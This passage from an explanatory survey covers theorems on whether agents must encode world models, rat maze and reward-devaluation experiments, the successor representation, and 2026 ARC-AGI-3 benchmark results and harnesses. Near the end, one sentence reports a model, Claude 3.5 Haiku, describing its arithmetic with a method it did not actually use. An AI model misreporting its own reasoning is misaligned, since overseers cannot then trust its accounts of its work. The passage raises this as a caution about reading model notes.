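Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the real states, even if the agent can't observe them, and the theorem still holds. Given unlimited time, a blind robot that moves at random will reach the block and try to pick it up 50 times. To choose its first move well, it still needs to know how often the gripper works. It can then achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the robot also had to hurry, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

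The result doesn't always hold if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, for example, no such goal depends on the transition probabilities, so a perfect agent doesn't need to know them.

Nayebi therefore asks what such an agent must know about future observations. In his tests, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. A simple bet shows only whether the agent treats the observation as more or less likely than not, so the agent can bet the same way whether the observation has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance. To estimate the probability the agent assigns, an examiner can ask it to choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.05.

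The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot in the corridor with a lamp that is right 80 per cent of the time reaches the junction and has to bet on which side the prize is. A robot that remembers the lamp wins 80 per cent of its bets. If its memory is the same after a left lamp as after a right one, it wins only 50 per cent on average, which is 37.5 per cent less than the best possible. Nayebi's theorem gives exactly this figure as the minimum loss. A robot with a smaller average loss must keep some information about the lamp.

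Like the original theorem, this result is about what information an agent's memory must keep. It rules out memories that discard useful distinctions between histories, but it doesn't show that an agent must store a belief state in any particular form. A complete table of histories meets the requirement automatically because it keeps every history separate.

An examiner must be able to return to a hidden situation to ask many questions about it. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment can restart, so the examiner can recreate a history and ask again. They show that an agent optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. Recreating a long history exactly could take a huge number of tries, but accepting histories that lead to nearly the same belief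 state reduces this number exponentially and adds only a small error.

### Agents with narrower abilities

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any imperfect agent of a common type, and any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will make the agent exceed that rate. Their proof covers deterministic agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, ignoring earlier history. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which sets the maximum depth in advance. But it means that considering deeper goals isn't enough to prove that an imperfect agent of this type encodes an ever more accurate model.

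Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, because a task on a website may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting an order, while errors elsewhere do no harm. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With P = 0.3 and 50 attempts, a perfect agent prefers 15 successes to either 14 or 16. This gives an estimate of 15.5/51 = 0.304, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.01.

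The advantage is smaller for imperfect agents. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the limit is about 0.04, and most of this remains no matter how many attempts the goal includes. The method also requires the true transition probability as an input when certifying a transition, so it is better suited to checking an agent against a known environment than to exploring an unknown one.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach to prove that if an agent can carry out only a limited set of intentions, its policy encodes a partial world model covering the actions relevant to those intentions. The error shrinks with depth at a rate of 1/√n, but it grows rapidly if the set of intentions is badly specified.

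An agent with a single goal is the narrowest case. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the goals in the original theorem unnatural and instead study an agent that maximises reward. Each state has a fixed reward, and the agent tries to collect as much as possible over time. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from seeing the best policy.

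In an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is best gives an observer exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities, if the observer starts by treating all possible sets of them as equally likely. A deterministic agent that acts on the present state has m^n possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in m^n. The amount of information is the same for any rewards, provided they aren't equal in every state, and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

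In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The policy is a table of 20 entries, each naming one of the five actions, and writing it down takes the same 46 bits. The table therefore contains only information about the environment, but 46 bits are far too few to reconstruct the 2,000 transition probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

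## Changed mazes and unfamiliar games: when the rules must be learned

The agents in these theorems know their environment before they receive a goal. A rat in a strange maze first has to learn which turns lead where, and has to learn again if somebody moves the food or the walls. Psychologists have used such changes for nearly a century to test whether animals store habits or something more like a map. AI researchers now run a similar test with video games whose rules the AI has to learn.

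### Rats that learned without food

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists accepted Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the action an animal has just taken in it. On this view, a rat learns a maze by acquiring condition-action rules, such as "at the third junction, turn left", and it shouldn't acquire them without a reward.

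Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930. Hungry rats made one trip a day through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions, each with one arm that led to a dead end, and the experimenters counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, a second group never did, and a third group found food only from day 11 onwards.

A figure in a Macmillan psychology textbook shows the results. The rats that were always fed made steadily fewer errors, while the unfed rats kept making many. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. According to another Macmillan textbook, these rats did as well from then on as the first group, which had already eaten there eleven times.

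Tolman concluded that the third group had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze while wandering, and used it only when there was a reason to. He called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) infers from the experiment that rewards may matter less to learning than behaviourists had supposed, and that an animal can learn without changing its behaviour.

Stimulus-response theorists found several ways to explain the drop without a map. The experimenters took the unfed rats out at the end of the maze and returned them to their cages. This small reward could have built weak habits of turning the right way, and the unfed rats' errors did fall slightly over the days. In his later theory, Clark Hull let the size of a reward affect how vigorously an animal performs its habits, not how strong they become. To explain this effect, Kenneth Spence proposed that a rat that has eaten in the goal box starts to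 chew and salivate slightly when it meets similar surroundings, and that the resulting sensations spur it on.

These replies weaken the law of effect but keep the table of turns. The experiment can't rule them out, because a rat with one stored turn for each junction and no earlier motive to use it would behave the same way on day 12. The experiment is good evidence that rats can learn a maze with little or no reward, but weaker evidence about how they store what they learn.

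Philosophers and psychologists usually treat Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" as the point where he gave up behaviourism for a theory of inner representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that they badly distort the article by interpreting it in light of later psychology.

### Spoiling the reward

A sharper test changes what a reward is worth after the animal has learned how to get it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, so that it came to avoid that food. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. Finally, all the rats got the lever back, but pressing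 it no longer produced anything.

If the lever had still delivered spoiled food, the rats could have learned from each unpleasant result to press less. With no food delivered, a stimulus-response habit should be equally strong in both groups, because the lever looks the same and nothing bad has ever followed a press. But the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less. Illness alone doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats must have combined two facts learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

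Devaluation doesn't always have this effect. In 1982, Adams reported that rats pressed less for a devalued food after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. With enough practice, the action seems to become a habit that no longer depends on what it produces.

### A maze with two boxes

A small example shows why these tests distinguish stored values from planning. At the start of a maze, a rat can go left into room L or right into room R. Room L leads to box 1, with 8 food pellets, and room R leads to box 2, with 2 pellets. A model-free rat has learned a value of 8 for going left and for continuing from L, and a value of 2 for going right and for continuing from R.

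The experimenter now moves all 8 pellets from box 1 to box 2, so box 1 is empty and box 2 holds 10. After each action, the rat moves that action's stored value halfway towards a target. In room L, the target is the number of pellets in the box. At the start of the maze, it is the value stored for the next step. The rat always takes the action with the higher stored value.

| Trips since the food moved | Value of "left" at the start | Value of going on from L |
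|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

After the first trip, the rat has found box 1 empty but still values "left" as highly as before, because the trip lowered only the value learned in room L. The rat makes five fruitless trips before the value of "left" falls below 2 and it tries the other way.

A model-based rat stores which room leads to which box and how much food each box holds. If the experimenter lets it see the new amounts, it updates the two amounts, works out that left now leads to 0 pellets and right to 10, and goes right on its first trip. If it doesn't see the change, it goes left once, finds box 1 empty, and goes right on the next trip.

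### Storing where actions lead

Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate method in 1993, the successor representation. For each place, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other place afterwards, usually counting later visits for less. It stores the rewards separately. The value of a place s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there.

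In the small maze, the rat expects to visit box 1 once after going left and box 2 once after going right. When the pellets move, it only has to change R. It multiplies again and gets 1 × 0 = 0 for left and 1 × 10 = 10 for right, so it adapts as quickly as the model-based rat without tracing a route through the maze.

A rat with a successor representation does worse when the walls move. Suppose the experimenter puts 8 pellets back in box 1 and 2 in box 2, then rebuilds the passages so that L leads to box 2 and R to box 1. The rat learns this by being set down in each room a few times, but never at the start. A model-based rat can combine the new passages with what it knows about the two doors, and it goes right. The rat with a successor representation still has its old predictions for the start, so it values "left" at 8, goes left and finds 2 pellets. If it corrects its predictions by half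 on each trip, the value of "left" falls to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, but never below the 2 it still assigns to "right", so it will keep going left unless it sometimes explores.

The stored visits also depend on the animal's current habits. If food appears in a place the rat almost never goes, its predictions are little help in getting there.

Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants first learned two chains of events, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. They then saw only the later parts of the chains, where the researchers had swapped either the rewards or the connections. Finally, they said which starting point they preferred.

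An agent with only stored values for the starting points would keep its preference whether the rewards or the connections had changed. A planner would change its preference equally in both cases, and an agent with a successor representation would change it only when the rewards had moved. People changed their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards had moved. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment in which participants made a series of choices. The researchers concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with some planning.

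### Why a brain might keep more than one method

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) offers an explanation for why rats sometimes plan and sometimes follow habits. Planning makes good use of scarce experience, because a single new fact about a passage can affect every route that includes it. But searching many possible futures takes time and memory. A rat that considered every sequence of turns at 14 two-way junctions would have to compare 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them. If the animal cuts the search short, its estimates contain errors that more experience won't remove. Stored values take little effort to use but need a lot of experience to become accurate.

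In their model, the brain runs both methods and follows the one whose estimate is more certain at that moment. Early in training, planning is more reliable, and the rat responds to devaluation. After hundreds of presses, the stored value is more reliable, and the rat goes on pressing for food it no longer wants. The effects of brain damage fit this account. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, but rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act from habit almost from the beginning.

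Later work has made this division less clear. De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to create habits in people by training them for longer. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) argued that habits may not store values, since repeating an action could strengthen it whether or not a reward follows. Collins and Cockburn (2020) warned that sorting learning into two kinds can hide other processes, such as short-term memory, that affect the same choices.

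One common test also distinguishes planners from agents with stored values less reliably than researchers had assumed. In this test, each of two choices, A and B, usually leads to its own place but sometimes leads to the other one. If A leads to B's usual place and a reward follows, an agent with stored values tends to repeat A, whereas a planner switches to B. People do some of each. But Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning if it keeps track of which place currently gives rewards and has one habit for each case. These habits form a two-row lookup table, and the agent uses a good summary of the past to select the row.

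### Skill that money can buy

The same ambiguity affects tests of artificial intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying training data. A lookup table is the extreme case, since all its skill comes from whoever filled it in. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. This requires test tasks that neither the system nor its developers could prepare for.

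Chollet published the first set of such puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the same year. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A harder version followed in 2025.

Keeping such puzzles unfamiliar has been difficult. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. This would cover the range of likely puzzles so densely that the model would need to work out very little during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. In one test, it gave grids of plain numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC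 puzzles use for those numbers.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games released in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine earlier mechanics or add new ones.

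The games assume basic knowledge that nearly all people share, such as that objects persist and can collide, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the opening level by luck.

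Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. Hiding games is necessary because a lookup table is enough for the public ones. The foundation has released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying moves recorded from human players.

The scoring counts only actions that affect the game. For each level that a system completes, the score is

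(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for the people who completed the level on first meeting the game. Ten members of the public tried each game. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 4 per cent. Official tests stop a system that uses more than five times the human median. (The highest score for a level is 115 per cent in the paper's text and in *Memento 3* (2026), although the paper's own formula would allow 132.)

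Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25 per cent for the game.

This method favours agents that learn rules over agents that map a game by trying everything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used a graph to play a preview version of the games, recording the situations the agent met and the actions that connected them. The graph is a world model in table form, because each entry records a single transition and gives no prediction for untried ones. The preview ranked agents first by how many levels they completed, and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game. Under the later rules, a search that took 5,000 steps on a level with a baseline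 of 50 would score 0.01 per cent, if the test let it continue that long.

According to *Memento 3*, an agent under these rules can build a model, run it and replay past moves without adding to its action count. It can therefore save actions by trying them out in a simulation first.

### Winning with the wrong theory

At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the hidden games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent.

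ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used 160 recordings of two slightly newer models' moves and reasoning to study how they failed. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out how the action could help it win. In one game, the player must turn a container, then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the container turn and the paint pour, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 often mistook the games for familiar ones. For example, it treated a game about matching key shapes as Breakout and wasted moves testing Breakout's rules.

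A model could also win a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 decided that it had to click each target to fill it. It never recovered, and scored 2.04 per cent for the whole game.

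Researchers disagree about how much of the models' difficulty was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games designed to imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. This suggests that its low score didn't come mainly from an inability to discover rules, although the text versions could not copy the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs the benchmark.

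The foundation had concluded the opposite, that models can perceive the grids well enough if they have the right strategy. It based this on experiments with harnesses, which are programs that manage what a model sees, remembers and does. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. But the same harness left the score at zero in another game, and success in one game doesn't show that perception was adequate in the rest.

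Memory was a further problem, because a player, like the robot in the corridor, can't use what it has forgotten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings it completed all six levels of the paint game, while no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

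### Rulebooks, notes and programs

Scores rose quickly in the second half of 2026. The standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores with both setups. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a perfect score for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapted setup. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the successor's score with the standard setup in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and Claude Fable 5.2's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

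| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | about three times as high |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The recordings of GPT-6 Astra show in the most detail how such a model plays. With the standard setup, it wrote notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note about a puzzle with sliding parts reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes in order and names the parts by colour number. Other notes record the rules, the positions of the controls and unfinished plans.

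In a separate test, the model could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to compare predictions with what happened, so that it could detect errors in its model of the game.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understands the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The two rats in the small maze differ in a similar way. One rat's stored value wore down gradually over five trips, while the planner needed only one new fact to find the new route.

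Other researchers built harnesses that require a model to write its theory down. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the game's rules as a program that predicts the next state from the present one and an action.
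3. It runs the program on all the moves so far and corrects any prediction that was wrong.
4. It searches for a winning sequence inside the program, then carries it out in the real game.

If the game does something unexpected, the model revises the program and plans again. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33 per cent on the public games, scored 95.35 per cent with Schema. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. According to the full paper, *Schema* (2026), the test covered all 183 levels of the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

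*Memento 3* also uses a written rulebook, and treats each observation as a way to eliminate theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives a 50 per cent chance that a key moves a block, 30 per cent that it rotates the block and 20 per cent that it swaps the block with its neighbour. These probabilities are a belief state about the rules rather than about the positions of things. The agent presses the key, and the block turns but stays where it is. In these games the same action in the same state always has the same result, so this observation rules out moving and swapping. If the block were a plain square that looked the same after turning, the agent would see no change. If the neighbour were also identical to the block, this would rule out only moving, and the chances of rotating and swapping would become 60 and 40 per cent.

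Such methods don't require the largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with built-in Engram tables. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a theory about a game, then saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts in files it can read later. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything it learns about that game is in its text. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on one graphics processor for nine hours.

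### What the scores leave open

The program that replays human moves and a system that discovers the rules can both score 100 per cent on the public games. Replaying recorded moves won't work on the hidden games, but we can't tell from a score on them how many similar games a model was trained on. A model trained on thousands of invented puzzle games might recognise a familiar type and recall what usually works. That would be useful generalisation, but closer to Chollet's bought skill than to working out an unfamiliar world.

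We also can't tell from a score what the model carries from one turn to the next. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent when only the setup changed. (Its 99.9 per cent came from a lower effort setting.) The increase was even larger, from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, with reasoning effort set to "none", so saved reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model probably also benefited from keeping more of the game's history. The low scores with the standard setup therefore reflect what the model retained between turns as much as its ability to model a game.

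Notes and programs are easier to read than a network's internal activity, but a model may not act on what it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained its addition with a method it hadn't used. In Schema, the program's role is clear because the search for a winning sequence runs inside it. In GPT-6 Astra's standard runs, the notes must affect its play to some extent, since the model relies on them to remember earlier turns. In the adapted setup, where the model scored highest, outsiders cannot see the saved reasoning.

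The games also cover a narrow range of worlds. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system can learn the probabilities that the theorem about general agents concerns. Players also never encounter anything from outside the grid, like the glue that made the block-stacking robot fail.

The devaluation experiment suggests a more direct test. After an agent has learned a game, an examiner could change the goal, tell the agent about the change and watch its next move before it receives any feedback. An agent that had only stored successful moves would repeat them, while one with a usable model could plan for the new goal immediately. The examiner could also test for the weakness of the successor representation by changing what one key does, instead of the goal, and showing the effect only late in the level.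 An agent that plans from the rules should change its moves from the start of the level.
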